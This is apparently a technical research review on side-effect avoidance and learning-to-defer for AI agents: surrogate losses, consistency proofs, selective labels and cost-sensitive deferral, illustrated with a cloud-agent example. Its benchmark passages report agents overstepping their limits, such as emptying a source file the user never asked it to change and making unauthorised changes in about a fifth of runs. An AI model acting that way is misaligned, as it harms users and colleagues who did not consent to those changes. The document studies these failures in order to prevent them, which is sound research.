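In four simulated settings, this method caused about as much harm from side effects as the alternatives, or less. Corrections taught the robot quickly but required a person to watch it constantly. Combining forms of feedback often helped, although the best order varied. Demonstrations worked better before corrections when the robot pushed a box, but after corrections when it had to avoid vases. Avoiding harm took longer. In a simulated city, the average cost of reaching the goal was 49.2, compared with 36.1 for a robot that ignored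 side effects.

The robot initially assumes that all its actions are safe, the opposite of Zhang and colleagues' default. That may be acceptable while it trains under supervision, but it would be dangerous for an agent with access to a production database. The study also simulated the human feedback and assumed it was immediate and accurate.

### Do the assumptions hold for agents built on language models?

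Zhang and colleagues assume that the agent has a complete model of the world and a ready-made list of features, and that the user's answers are independent and correct. Generally, none of these assumptions holds for agents built on language models, though recent work relaxes some of them.

An agent that runs commands on a computer doesn't have a complete model of what they will change, and the safety guarantee covers only changes the agent predicts. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, offer a partial substitute. Each tool in their test environment comes with a declaration of whether it reads, writes or destroys something, and which resources it affects. An agent could sort those declared changes into free, locked and unknown. But an agent that knows a tool will stop a machine still may not know that a colleague needs the machine's report. When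 they trained small models to confirm destructive actions, the habit carried over only partly to unfamiliar tools, and adding the declarations to the tools' descriptions helped only a little.

Another option is to learn the model. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) trains a simulator and collects people's feedback on behaviour inside it. But having a simulator may not be enough. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026), agents often didn't use one, and on tasks that required action, it lowered their performance more often than it improved it.

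Some harm occurs even when the agent can easily predict the change. In an example from *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a user wants a script that appends one file to another and can safely run more than once. The agent prevents a second copy by emptying the source file, which the user never asked it to change. The agent emptied the file on purpose, so a better world model wouldn't have helped, but treating unknown features as locked would have. Leading agents completed 95% of the benchmark's 150 coding tasks, but only 37% without causing the harm being tested for. The harm rate is high partly because the benchmark includes only tasks on which an earlier agent had caused that harm.

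Listing the features is a problem even for robots. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, criticised Zhang and colleagues' method because a robot's model may include only the features its task requires. If it has no feature for the state of the rug, the robot can't ask about the rug. They suggested that the user change the surroundings instead, for example by removing the rug. This can also help when every route would dirty it.

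A language model can propose its own list. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026), the model suggests several things the user might want and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. The agent then simulates possible answers to a question and asks it only if the expected improvement in its plan exceeds the penalty for asking. In household planning tasks, the agent satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask, while asking roughly a fifth as many questions. *Value of Information* (2026) uses a similar rule but limits the agent to multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. Neither method needs to be given a list, but Zhang and colleagues' guarantee no longer holds, because the model's own list may be incomplete.

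Language models also have difficulty telling relevant features from irrelevant ones. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Questions to Decisions* with 43 planning tasks in which the agent had to ask for missing facts. They used minimax regret to calculate how much each fact mattered, and paired facts that changed the best plan with similar-sounding ones that didn't, much like b1 and b3. Three of the four models asked questions regularly, and before their first plan, those three uncovered 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of the lookalikes. On the larger tasks, the difference disappeared.

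Choosing what to ask is hard partly because a fact's importance depends on what else the agent knows. In one task with two vehicles, the first vehicle's return deadline had a regret of 0.353 on its own but 0.007 once the agent knew everything else. A 25-minute limit on rides had no effect on its own but a regret of 0.141 once the agent knew the other facts. An agent that scores each question separately would miss the ride limit.

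A planner that assumes answers are independent usually just asks more questions than it needs to. As Zhang and colleagues point out, if a user who lets the robot move one box would let it move them all, the robot could ask once. But actions that are permitted separately can be unsafe together. A company may let the cloud agent stop either of two backup machines but not both. If the agent asks about each machine separately, it can correctly be told yes both times and then stop both. Links between objects are common in office work, and agents seem to handle them badly. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, agents made unauthorised changes in about 22% of runs when the target belonged to a series or thread and 21% when related items were in other tools, compared with 9% when it stood alone.

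A truthful user can still give a wrong answer. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) describe a supervisor who has confused a switch that leads to a safe outcome with one that leads to an unsafe outcome. No reward function that looks right to the supervisor will make the robot press the correct switch. Likewise, a user may let the agent stop a machine because they have mistaken it for another. They may also permit something that mainly affects a coworker, whom Zhang and colleagues' agent never asks.

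Real users often leave out information, too. Tang and colleagues had 19 people answer an agent's questions in 79 sessions. After the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of replies didn't include the fact needed to correct it, compared with 7% for a standard simulated user. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that an agent can often act without asking if the user can easily correct it afterward, but their users were simulated, and real people's corrections may be less informative.

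## How can a deferral rule be learned from past reviews?

The cost rule requires the objection probability q for every side effect, and we have assumed so far that the reviewer is always right. In practice, an agent isn't given q, and its reviewers sometimes make mistakes. But a company that has used an agent for several months will have a log of the side effects its reviewers looked at, their answers and, in some cases, the outcomes. The agent can learn from that log when to ask.

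### The learning problem

When Madras and colleagues proposed learning to defer, they allowed for a human who knows things the model doesn't but may also be biased or inconsistent. Mozannar and Sontag gave the problem its now usual form in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*. Each past case has three parts:

- x: what the agent knew about the plan and its side effect
- y: the correct label, here "acceptable" or "objectionable"
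- m: the reviewer's answer

From these cases the system learns a classifier h, which gives the agent's own verdict, and a rejector r, which decides whether to defer. The aim is to minimise the average of

- ℓ(x, y, h(x)), the model's cost, on cases where r(x) = 0 and the agent acts on its own verdict
- ℓ_exp(x, y, m), the reviewer's cost, on cases where r(x) = 1 and the agent defers.

For the cloud agent, a verdict of "acceptable" means proceeding and "objectionable" means taking the detour. The costs are then:

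| What happens | Nobody would object | Somebody would object |
|---|---|---|
| The agent proceeds | 0 | 50 |
| The agent takes the detour | 5 | 5 |
| The agent asks and the reviewer says yes | 1 | 51 |
| The agent asks and the reviewer says no | 6 | 6 |

Only reviewer errors produce the 51 or the 6 in the "nobody would object" column, and the log shows how often each happens with real reviewers.

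The label y has to come from somewhere other than the reviewer's answer, such as a later complaint or a panel that looks at the case again. If the company copies m into y, the reviewer is right every time by definition, and the system can't learn where reviewers go wrong. (Who should define the correct label is a difficult question in itself.)

### The ideal rule

Mozannar and Sontag mostly analyse the simplest loss, in which any error by the model or the reviewer counts as 1 and asking the reviewer adds nothing. For a given x, the model's best verdict is the more probable label, so its chance of being right is that label's probability. The ideal rule is to defer when the reviewer's chance of being right on such cases is at least as high.

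Suppose the reviewer is an engineer who is right about 95% of machines in general but only 70% of those that produce finance reports. If the agent is 80% sure that nobody needs a certain finance report, it should decide for itself. If it is 90% sure that nobody needs an ordinary test machine, it should ask. Under a rule based only on its own confidence, the agent would be more likely to ask about the report than about the test machine.

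*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) gives a rule for an already trained model when asking the reviewer adds a fixed penalty. The model should defer if its expected loss exceeds the reviewer's by more than that penalty. When each option can be assigned any loss, the ideal rule is to choose the option with the lowest expected loss, as in the cloud example.

### Why training needs a substitute for the true cost

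A neural network learns by making small changes to its parameters in the direction that reduces its loss. The true loss doesn't provide a direction, because the network picks the option it scores highest. A tiny change in the scores usually changes no decision and leaves the loss the same, but occasionally it flips a decision and the loss jumps. Researchers therefore train on a surrogate loss, a smooth function that stands in for the true loss.

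A poorly chosen surrogate can produce the wrong rule. Madras and colleagues averaged the model's loss and the reviewer's loss, weighted by the probability of deferring. In a version that Mozannar and Sontag analysed, the best possible rejector compares the reviewer's error rate with the entropy of the model's prediction, a measure of how spread out its probabilities are. This entropy can be higher than the model's error rate. A model that gives 90% to "acceptable" is wrong 10% of the time but has an entropy of about 0.33, so the rejector would defer to a reviewer who is wrong 20% of the time, even though the model is more accurate.

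It also did badly in practice. Mozannar and Sontag tested their implementation on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, with a simulated reviewer who knew some classes perfectly and guessed on the rest. The system almost never deferred unless the reviewer knew at least eight classes. The network had memorised its training images, so its loss fell to nearly zero while the reviewer's did not change.

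### Deferral as an extra class

Mozannar and Sontag's own surrogate treats "ask" as one more class. The network has an output for each label and one for asking, and a softmax function turns its scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. For side effects there are three outputs: p_acceptable, p_objectionable and p_ask. The loss on one case is

−log p_y − [m = y] log p_ask,

where [m = y] is 1 if the reviewer was right and 0 otherwise. The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss, which pushes up the output for the correct label. The other pushes up "ask", but only on cases where the reviewer was right.

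Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, showed where the two terms come from. The true loss is 0 for a correct verdict, 1 for a wrong one, and the reviewer's error if the system asks. It is always the sum of three parts: 1 if the system doesn't name the correct label, including when it asks; another 1 if the reviewer was right and the system didn't ask; and minus 1 if the reviewer was right. The system's choice doesn't affect the third part, so training can ignore it. The other two are ordinary classification errors, and cross-entropy is a standard surrogate for each. The same derivation works for several reviewers and for any deferral loss between 0 and 1.

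#### Why it leads to the ideal rule

A surrogate is Bayes-consistent if minimising it over all possible functions also minimises the true cost. The proof for this one is short. Take all cases with the same x, let η_y be the probability that the label is y, and let a be the probability that the reviewer is right. The average loss on these cases is

−Σ η_y log p_y − a log p_ask.

The weights η_y add up to 1, so all the weights together add up to 1 + a. The loss is convex, and setting its derivatives to zero shows that it is lowest when each output is proportional to its weight:

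p_y = η_y / (1 + a) and p_ask = a / (1 + a).

All the outputs have the same denominator, so "ask" has the largest output exactly when a is at least as large as every η_y, which is the ideal rule.

For the test machine, the probability of "acceptable" is 0.9 and the reviewer is right 95% of the time. The weights are therefore 0.9, 0.1 and 0.95. Dividing each by their sum, 1.95, gives the optimal outputs: 0.46 for "acceptable", 0.05 for "objectionable" and 0.49 for "ask". The agent asks because the output for "ask" is slightly larger than the output for "acceptable".

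The proof chooses the best outputs for each x separately, which assumes unlimited training data and a network that can represent any function. Real networks have neither, so they need other guarantees. The outputs also aren't directly usable as probabilities, since an output of 0.46 here corresponds to a probability of 90%, and converting back can give impossible values.

#### How well it works with little data

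An alternative is to train one network to predict the label and another to predict whether the reviewer will be right, then defer to the reviewer when the second network's confidence is higher. This method is also consistent. On CIFAR-10, with a reviewer who knew five of the ten classes, the whole system was 93.4% accurate when trained with Mozannar and Sontag's loss and 92.5% accurate with the two-network method. With only 2,000 training images instead of 50,000, the accuracies were 70% and 62%.

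That looks promising for a company with a short log, but the system also asked for review much more often. With 2,000 images, it decided only 36% of cases itself, while the alternative decided 73%. The extra reviews are worthwhile only if an error is nearly five times as bad as a review, and the experiment did not penalize reviews.

### Unequal costs

Equal error costs are clearly wrong for side effects. Only 4% of the cloud agent's plans are objectionable, so always proceeding is right 96% of the time, more often than a reviewer who is right on 95% of both objectionable and acceptable plans. If the agent can't tell which plans are more likely to be objectionable, the ideal rule under equal costs is never to ask. The company then loses 2,000 units a week, compared with 1,530 if the agent asked about every plan.

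Mozannar and Sontag also give a more general loss that takes any set of costs:

−Σ (c_max − c_i) log p_i.

Here c_i is the cost of option i in a given case, and c_max is the cost of the worst option in that case. Each option's weight is the amount by which its cost falls below c_max.

Take the cloud agent at q = 0.1, with a reviewer who never errs. If nobody would object, proceeding costs 0, the detour 5 and asking 1. The worst cost is 5, so the weights are 5, 0 and 4. If somebody would object, the costs are 50, 5 and 6, and the weights are 0, 45 and 44. Averaging over the two possibilities gives:

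| Option | Average cost | Average weight | Optimal output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 5 | 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 | 0.26 |
| Detour | 5 | 0.1 × 45 = 4.5 | 0.26 |
| Ask | 1.5 | 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 44 = 8 | 0.47 |

The outputs are again proportional to the average weights. The average of c_max is the same for every option, so the option with the largest output always has the lowest expected cost. This loss is therefore Bayes-consistent too. The network learns which option has the lowest expected cost for each kind of plan without having to estimate q.

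Defining c_max as the worst cost in each case keeps the output for "ask" well above the others. If c_max were fixed at 50, the average weights would be 45, 45 and 48.5, and the outputs would be 0.32, 0.32 and 0.35. "Ask" would still have the highest output, but its lead would fall from 0.21 to 0.03, and a network trained on a few hundred reviews could easily miss a difference that small.

#### When a price on asking spoils the classifier

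Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, in *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2022), found a related problem whenever there is a fixed penalty for asking the reviewer. The penalty adds a term to the loss that rewards the network for giving some weight to every label, including wrong ones. When the label is certain and the reviewer is always wrong, the correct label's lead over any other is 1 / (1 + Lc), where L is the number of labels and c is the penalty for asking divided by the penalty for an error. At c = 0.1, the lead is 0.83 with two labels but 0.09 with 100. On a set of images with 100 classes, raising the penalty for asking made the network worse even on the images it had trained on. The problem should be much smaller for an agent that only sorts side effects into acceptable and objectionable, since it uses just two labels.

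They proposed two remedies. The company can train with no penalty for asking, estimate how likely the model and the reviewer are to be wrong, and add the penalty only when comparing the two estimates. Or it can freeze the classifier and train only the rejector with the penalty included. With the first remedy, if the reviewer gets busier and the penalty for a review rises from 1 unit to 3, the company changes one number, whereas the cost-sensitive loss would require new training. But errors in either estimate carry over directly into the decisions.

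Having several reviewers also makes the outputs smaller and closer together, even when asking carries no penalty. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *When More Experts Hurt* that each reviewer adds their own accuracy to the denominator. With five reviewers who are each right 95% of the time, the output for "acceptable" in the test-machine example falls from 0.46 to 0.16, and the output for "objectionable" falls from 0.05 to 0.02. In one of their experiments, adding simulated specialists in dog breeds made the system less accurate, although the specialists as a group knew more. To fix this, they count only one reviewer per training case, the one the network currently scores highest among those who were right.

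A more basic argument for training the classifier separately is that joint training can let it neglect cases the system plans to hand over. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) object in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* that this makes the system fragile, because the classifier must handle the cases it is worst at if no reviewer is available. A cloud agent that runs at night would regularly face this problem. It could take the detour until morning, but only if one exists.

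### Rare objections and missing answers

A log of 1,000 typical plans contains about 40 objections, which may involve many kinds of side effect. Alves and colleagues worked with a similar imbalance in simulated bank account applications, of which 1.1% were fraudulent. Accuracy is a useless measure there because a system that approved every application would be 98.9% accurate.

The method multiplies the loss on each training case by the cost of getting that case wrong, so minimising the weighted error rate also minimises the expected cost. When the cloud agent chooses between proceeding and the detour, a mistake costs 45 units if somebody would object and 5 if nobody would. With these weights, the 40 objections make up 27% of the total weight instead of 4%. The agent switches to the detour at q = 0.1, which is correct for an agent that can't ask. In tests with teams of nine simulated fraud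 analysts, the full method, which also limits each analyst's workload, reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average.

Developers also commonly copy the rare cases until both classes are the same size, or give them larger weights to the same effect. Cortes, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings*, criticise this because it trains the model on a distribution that differs from the real one, and they note that results have been inconsistent. If the cloud company copied each objection 24 times to get an even split, a plan with q = 0.01 would look like one with q of about 0.20. The agent would then ask about the plan, although under the cost rule it should proceed. Weights based on real costs don't have this problem as long as nobody applies the costs again when setting the threshold. Neither copying nor weighting adds information to the original forty objections.

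Cortes and colleagues study a different imbalance, where one decision-maker is the best choice for most cases and the learned rule leaves out the others. An agent that should proceed with 90% of its plans could similarly learn to proceed with nearly all of them. Their method sets a separate confidence margin for each decision-maker so that training doesn't neglect the rarely chosen ones.

The log may also contain labels without the reviewer's answers, for instance when a colleague complained about something nobody had reviewed. Mozannar and Sontag tested this case using 5,000 images with human answers and 50,000 with only the correct label. They trained a network on the smaller set to predict whether the human would be wrong, used its predictions to fill in the larger set, and then trained on both. The system reached 96.3% accuracy, compared with 95.1% for the method that compares confidence.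 However, it again asked the human far more often (48% of cases versus 21%).

Many methods for learning from several reviewers require every reviewer's answer to every case. The method of Alves and colleagues needs only one answer per case, because it trains a single model on the whole team's answers, with the reviewer's identity as an input. This fits an ordinary review log much better. Madras and colleagues suggested that a company could also use decisions by people other than its own reviewers, since human errors tend to follow common patterns. That seems less safe for side effects, where reviewers are often useful because of their local knowledge.

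### Plans that nobody reviewed

The most serious gap in the log arises because the agent decided what went into it. If the agent took a detour, the log has no label for the plan it avoided. If it proceeded without asking, a complaint may supply a label later, but the absence of a complaint doesn't. A colleague whose report is missing may not have noticed yet, or may not know whom to blame.

A log of past reviews mostly covers plans that looked doubtful, so a model that does well on them may do badly on the rest. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes this as the selective labels problem, in which an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone observes. Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised the problem for machine learning in 2017, but medical researchers have known a version of it since at least the 1980s. If only patients who look ill get the definitive test,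 estimates of a cheaper test's accuracy will be biased.

If the agent knows why each plan was reviewed, it can correct for the selection by giving more weight to reviewed plans that were unlikely to be chosen. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) sets out when such corrections work. The data must include everything that influenced both the selection and the outcome, and every kind of case must have had some chance of being labeled. Human officials often choose cases using information that nobody recorded. An agent can record exactly what its own rule used, but if a user steps in because they remember last year's outage, the selection again depends on unrecorded information.

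The other condition is harder to meet. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) calls it rarely reasonable, because cases that humans find easy to dismiss never receive labels. A threshold rule has the same effect, since an agent that never asks below q = 0.022 leaves no reviews of such plans in the log to give more weight to. The paper adds that ordinary learning to defer doesn't directly apply, because nobody can tell how accurate the human or the machine is on unlabelled cases. For that reason, it suggests deferring on them.

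The company can also infer some labels from consistent behaviour. If every engineer deletes a certain kind of temporary file without hesitation, the agent could treat the deletion as acceptable even though no one has reviewed it. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) combines observed outcomes with decisions on which experts consistently agree. In simulations based on child-maltreatment hotlines, the combination did best in every case except its known failure mode. But a team can be consistently wrong about a side effect that bothers only another department.

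#### Asking in order to learn

Otherwise the company has to collect new labels. The simplest way is to review a random sample of the plans the agent would have carried out unasked. If the company samples 2% of the 900 safe-looking plans each week, it has 18 extra plans to review. After ten weeks it would expect about two objections if q is 1% and nine if q is 5%, which is usually enough to tell the two apart.

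Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, argue that a fixed allowance for labelling wastes reviewers' time because it can't adapt when the number of cases rises and falls. Their system for moderating social media posts sends a post to a human if the human's verdict would help with that post, or if the system is unsure about that type of post and a label would improve later decisions. Posts sent for learning go to the front of the queue, but only one can wait at a time, so that they don't crowd out ordinary reviews.

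Without such a provision, an early mistake can become permanent. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) study a system that receives a label only when it defers. If the first few reviews of some kind of case happen to go well, the system overestimates its accuracy, stops deferring on such cases, and never gets the labels that would correct the estimate. Their algorithm instead uses a pessimistic estimate, the lowest accuracy still compatible with the reviews so far. When there are few reviews, the estimate is low and the system defers. As reviews accumulate, the estimate approaches the true accuracy. They proved that the extra loss from having to learn grows only slowly with the number of cases, and that no algorithm can do much better.

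When costs are as lopsided as the cloud company's, the agent can still need many reviews. Over a year of 52,000 plans, and ignoring the queue, it would need about 590 reviews of one kind of side effect, all without an objection, before it stopped asking about that kind. After 20 such reviews, its pessimistic estimate of q would still be 48%. Getting 590 reviews is manageable for shutting down test machines, which happens every day, but not for side effects that come up twice a year. For those, the agent has to group side effects that seem similar and assume that they really are.

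Saketos and colleagues' system can only answer or defer, so pessimism always makes it defer, but the cloud agent can also take the detour. Before any reviews, the most pessimistic q is 1. That is above the upper limit of 0.80, so the agent would take the detour without asking and learn nothing. To keep learning, it would have to proceed only when the highest plausible q is low enough, take the detour only when the lowest plausible q is above 0.80, and ask otherwise.

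## Do the guarantees hold for the limited models used in practice?

The extra-class loss is Bayes-consistent, but that guarantee assumes unlimited data and a network that can represent any function. A real system can represent only a limited set of functions, called its model class, which may not include the ideal rule.

The model class can be quite small. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, point out that developers increasingly train only the last, linear layer of a large pre-trained network. Small classes also suit learning to defer, where data is expensive because each training case needs both a correct label and a reviewer's answer.

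### Training the classifier without the reviewer

Suppose the cloud agent is considering 100 machines, 60 from the test team and 40 from finance. Half of each group are busy. The busy test machines are running forgotten scripts, so nobody minds losing them, but the quiet ones hold set-ups that engineers want to keep. In finance, the busy machines produce reports and the quiet ones are obsolete. The classifier can learn only one rule about busy and quiet machines, which it applies to both groups. The reviewer is an engineer who knows the test machines perfectly but guesses about the finance machines and is right half the time.

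If the company trains the classifier first, the classifier learns the rule for test machines, because that rule is right 60 times out of 100. It is then wrong about all 40 finance machines. The deferral rule sends those to the engineer, who gets 20 right, so 80 decisions are right in total. But if the classifier learns the finance rule and the engineer handles the test machines, all 100 decisions are right. The engineer must then answer 60 questions instead of 40, and the classifier is useless on test machines when the engineer is away.

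*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* contains the original two-group example, in which every rule must be a straight line. The expert is perfect on the larger group. Part of that group needs a complicated curve to separate its labels, and part needs information that only the expert has. A line could separate the labels in the smaller group, but a line fitted to both groups together is likely to fail on both.

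Mozannar and Sontag tested this on 200 randomly generated two-group problems. Their system was 6.39 percentage points more accurate on average than the method that trains two models separately and compares their confidence. However, to get this result they had to change their loss so that it no longer trains the network to predict the correct label when the reviewer was right. With the original loss, the system only matched the confidence method.

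The changed version isn't Bayes-consistent. Suppose the agent is 80% sure that nobody needs the finance report, and the reviewer is right 70% of the time. If the reviewer errs equally often on both labels, the weight on "acceptable" falls to 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, while the weight on "ask" is 0.70, so the agent asks the reviewer even though the reviewer is less accurate.

### Realizable consistency

In the machine example, the model class contains a classifier and a deferral rule that together make no errors. A loss is realizable-consistent if minimising it over a class finds such a pair whenever the class contains one. Mozannar and colleagues showed that neither the extra-class loss nor another popular Bayes-consistent loss has this property.

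A single training case shows why. Suppose the correct label is "acceptable", the reviewer was right, and the network gives 0.98 to "ask" and 0.01 to each label. Asking is a good decision here, but the extra-class loss is −log 0.01 − log 0.98 = 4.63. If the network splits its output almost evenly between "acceptable" and "ask", the loss is only about 1.4. Training therefore pushes the classifier to learn cases that the reviewer could handle, and a limited classifier may be able to do this only by getting other cases wrong.

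Their new loss adds the two outputs before taking the logarithm:

−2 log(p_y + [m = y] p_ask).

It is only 0.02 in the same case. When the reviewer is right, the network can output the label or defer to the reviewer, and neither choice is penalized.

Training therefore finds an error-free pair if there is one. Linear models and common neural networks allow all the scores of such a pair to be multiplied by a large number, which puts nearly all the output on the chosen option. That option is always a right one, so the loss approaches zero. A system that makes a wrong decision gives the right options at most two-thirds of the output, so its loss on that case is at least −2 log(2/3), or 0.81. A system whose loss is close to zero therefore makes almost no errors.

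Mozannar and colleagues proved that even when a linear classifier and a linear deferral rule exist that together make no errors, no efficient algorithm can always find a pair with an error rate noticeably below 50%, unless NP = RP, which few computer scientists believe. Without deferral, a perfect linear classifier is easy to find when one exists. The new loss isn't convex, so training can get stuck before reaching the minimum, although it still reached zero training error in their linear tests.

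They also give an exact method for linear rules, a mixed-integer linear program. Each training case has two yes-or-no variables, one for whether the system defers and one for whether the classifier is wrong. A solver searches for the classifier and deferral rule that together give the fewest errors. A company can cap the number of questions by adding one constraint. The method is practical only for moderately sized problems.

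The table gives the accuracy of the whole system, in percent, on some of their tests.

| Test | New loss | Extra-class loss | Comparing confidence | Model's confidence only | Loss of Madras and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, perfect pair exists | 97.9 | 89.1 | 91.8 | 88.2 | 99.2 |
| Synthetic, no perfect pair | 87.9 | 82.8 | 83.6 | 79.7 | 77.4 |
| CIFAR-10, reviewer knows five classes | 79.5 | 78.5 | 62.1 | 74.7 | 55.0 |
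| Hate speech | 92.4 | 91.3 | 92.1 | 92.6 | 90.7 |
| Very noisy photographs | 75.5 | 70.7 | 74.3 | 75.6 | 60.4 |
| Chest X-rays (airspace opacity) | 91.3 | 90.8 | 90.5 | 89.9 | 89.4 |

The new loss helps a lot on the synthetic data, which suits it. On each of the nine tasks with real human answers, it was within about a point of the best method, but a rule that used only the model's own confidence did slightly better on five of them. The version in these tests also mixes in an ordinary classification loss, so the guarantee no longer holds. Mozannar and colleagues recommend trying the confidence comparison first.

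Realizable consistency has a more basic limitation for side effects, because it applies only when some pair in the class has a total cost of zero. If every review costs 1 unit, an agent that ever needs to ask can't reach zero, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

### Combining the guarantees

Mozannar and colleagues couldn't determine whether their loss was also Bayes-consistent. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, proved that it is when the only costs are errors. They started by rewriting the true loss. If c is the cost of asking in a given case, on a scale where a wrong verdict costs 1, the true loss is the sum of

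- c, if the system doesn't name the correct label, and
- 1 − c, if it neither names the correct label nor asks.

A correct verdict then costs 0, asking costs c, and a wrong verdict costs 1, as it should. To get a smooth loss, they replace the first condition with a decreasing function of p_y and the second with the same function of p_y + p_ask. Using −log gives half the 2023 loss. Using 1 − t gives

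1 − p_y − (1 − c) p_ask,

which is the average true cost if the system chose each option at random with the probability the network gives it. This version is Bayes-consistent and realizable-consistent for any cost of asking between 0 and 1.

It doesn't quite fit the cloud company's costs, because it treats all wrong verdicts as equally bad. The company could weight each training case by the cost of getting it wrong, 45 or 5 units. But a mistaken review would then cost slightly more than a wrong verdict, since the company also pays for the review, and the proof doesn't allow that.

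On three datasets with real human answers, the best version of the new loss beat the best older loss by 0.02 to 0.16 points, less than the variation between runs. On one image dataset, models trained with the new loss handled 77% of cases without asking a human, compared with 64–68% for the older losses, at about the same accuracy. That would save reviewers time, but it didn't happen on the other two datasets.

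#### What an H-consistency bound means

An H-consistency bound, where H is the model class, guarantees that if training brings the surrogate loss close to the lowest value the class can reach, the true loss is also close to its lowest value in the class. The bound quantifies how close. It holds even if training stops short of the minimum, and whether or not a perfect pair exists.

If the surrogate loss is within ε of its minimum, the true cost is within √(2ε) of its own minimum for the −log version, leaving aside a correction, and within 3ε for the 1 − t version with two labels. If ε is 0.02, these limits are 20 and 6 percentage points. Neither is much use to the cloud company, because an agent that always proceeds is wrong about only 4% of plans. To limit the extra errors to one percentage point with the −log version, the surrogate loss would have to be within 0.00005 of its minimum.

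The correction, called the minimisability gap, measures how much worse the class does because the same function has to be used for every case. It is zero for the class of all functions, so a bound of this kind implies Bayes-consistency. For a limited class it can be large, and it depends on probabilities the company doesn't know.

So a loss can have an H-consistency bound and still miss a perfect pair. The extra-class loss is an example, since its gap can stay positive even when the class contains one. Conversely, the loss of Madras and colleagues is realizable-consistent but not Bayes-consistent, so it has no such bound.

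### One stage or two?

The methods discussed so far train the classifier and the deferral rule together, in one stage. Two-stage training starts with an existing classifier and trains only the deferral rule. *A Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer Approach for Multi-Task Learning* (2024) attributes the interest in this approach to large pre-trained models. Two-stage training fits most deployed agents, because a company that rents a language model usually can't retrain it but can train a small rule for when the agent asks a human.

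In *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022) bound how much two-stage training can lose. Their bounds use the VC dimension, which is the largest number of cases that a class can label in every possible way. If the classifier's class has dimension d, two-stage training makes at least 1/(d + 1) more errors per case for some combination of data and expert. A single cutoff has d = 2, so the difference can be at least 33 percentage points, compared with 20 in the machine example. For suitable classes, the difference is at most the deferral rule's dimension divided by the classifier's. Learning about the reviewer therefore helps a rich classifier less.

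The theorem may not apply to an agent built on a large language model, because it assumes that the first stage found the best classifier for the task. A general-purpose model has not been trained on data about the company's machines, and its errors may have nothing to do with the size of its model class.

Two-stage training also makes better use of the log, because cases without a reviewer's answer can still help train the classifier. Charusaie and colleagues proved that this can improve the guarantee for small samples if the best possible classifier is in the class.

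With one existing model and one reviewer, the training is simple. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) give each plan a score s, and the agent asks when s is positive. The loss on a case is

c_act log(1 + e^(−s)) + c_ask log(1 + e^s),

where c_act is what the agent's own choice would cost and c_ask is what asking would cost. The average loss is lowest when s is the logarithm of the average c_act divided by the average c_ask, so s is positive exactly when asking is cheaper. For the machine that may produce the nightly report, the agent's own best choice is the detour. That costs 5 and asking costs 2.2, so s = log(5 / 2.2) = 0.82 and the agent asks. For a plan with q = 0.01, proceeding costs 0.5 and asking 1.05, so s = −0.74 and it proceeds.

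This loss has all three guarantees and works with the cloud company's unequal costs as they are. If the deferral rule is linear, the loss is also convex, because the hard part was choosing the classifier at the same time. This seems to be the most useful result of the group for a company with a rented model.

#### Several reviewers

The 2025 paper also extends the guarantees to several experts. For one-stage training, the extension does not cover the −log version, but the 1 − t version keeps all three guarantees. For two-stage training with more than two options, the proof of realizable consistency assumes that at most one option, including the existing model, is right in any given case. This assumption generally fails for side effects. For example, if the agent and two engineers all know that a temporary file is disposable, three options are right.

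The experiments used simulated experts who each knew different classes. On synthetic data with a perfect solution, the new one-stage losses came close to 100% accuracy and the older ones didn't. On standard image sets, accuracy was about the same, but how often the system asked an expert could vary greatly between losses. On photographs of house numbers, the system trained with a new loss decided 27% of cases itself, compared with 65% and 79% for two older losses, and was less than half a percentage point more accurate. These tests did not penalize asking an expert. A company that pays for reviews would have to include their price in the loss before using it.

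### Choosing what to show the reviewer

An agent that asks a question also has to decide what evidence to attach to it. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) train a system to choose an expert and a source of extra information together, before seeing the information, with a fee for each. The best pair has the lowest expected loss plus fees. For any one expert, a source is worth including only if it reduces the expected loss by more than its fee.

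Suppose the cloud agent can ask either the engineer or the finance colleague about the machine, for 1 unit. It can attach the machine's job schedule, which takes 0.3 units of reading time, or a log of who opened its reports, which takes 0.5. With invented figures for the harm from the reviewer's mistakes, the expected costs are:

| Evidence | Engineer | Finance colleague |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 + 1 = 3.0 | 3.0 + 1 = 4.0 |
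| Job schedule | 1.8 + 1.3 = 3.1 | 0.4 + 1.3 = 1.7 |
| Report access log | 0.8 + 1.5 = 2.3 | 2.9 + 1.5 = 4.4 |

The engineer already knows roughly what the machine does, so the schedule isn't worth reading. The colleague knows which reports she uses but not which machine makes them, and she can learn that from the schedule. An agent that picked the reviewer first would choose the engineer and end up with a cost of 2.3, while one that chose the reviewer and whether to use the schedule together would end up with 1.7.

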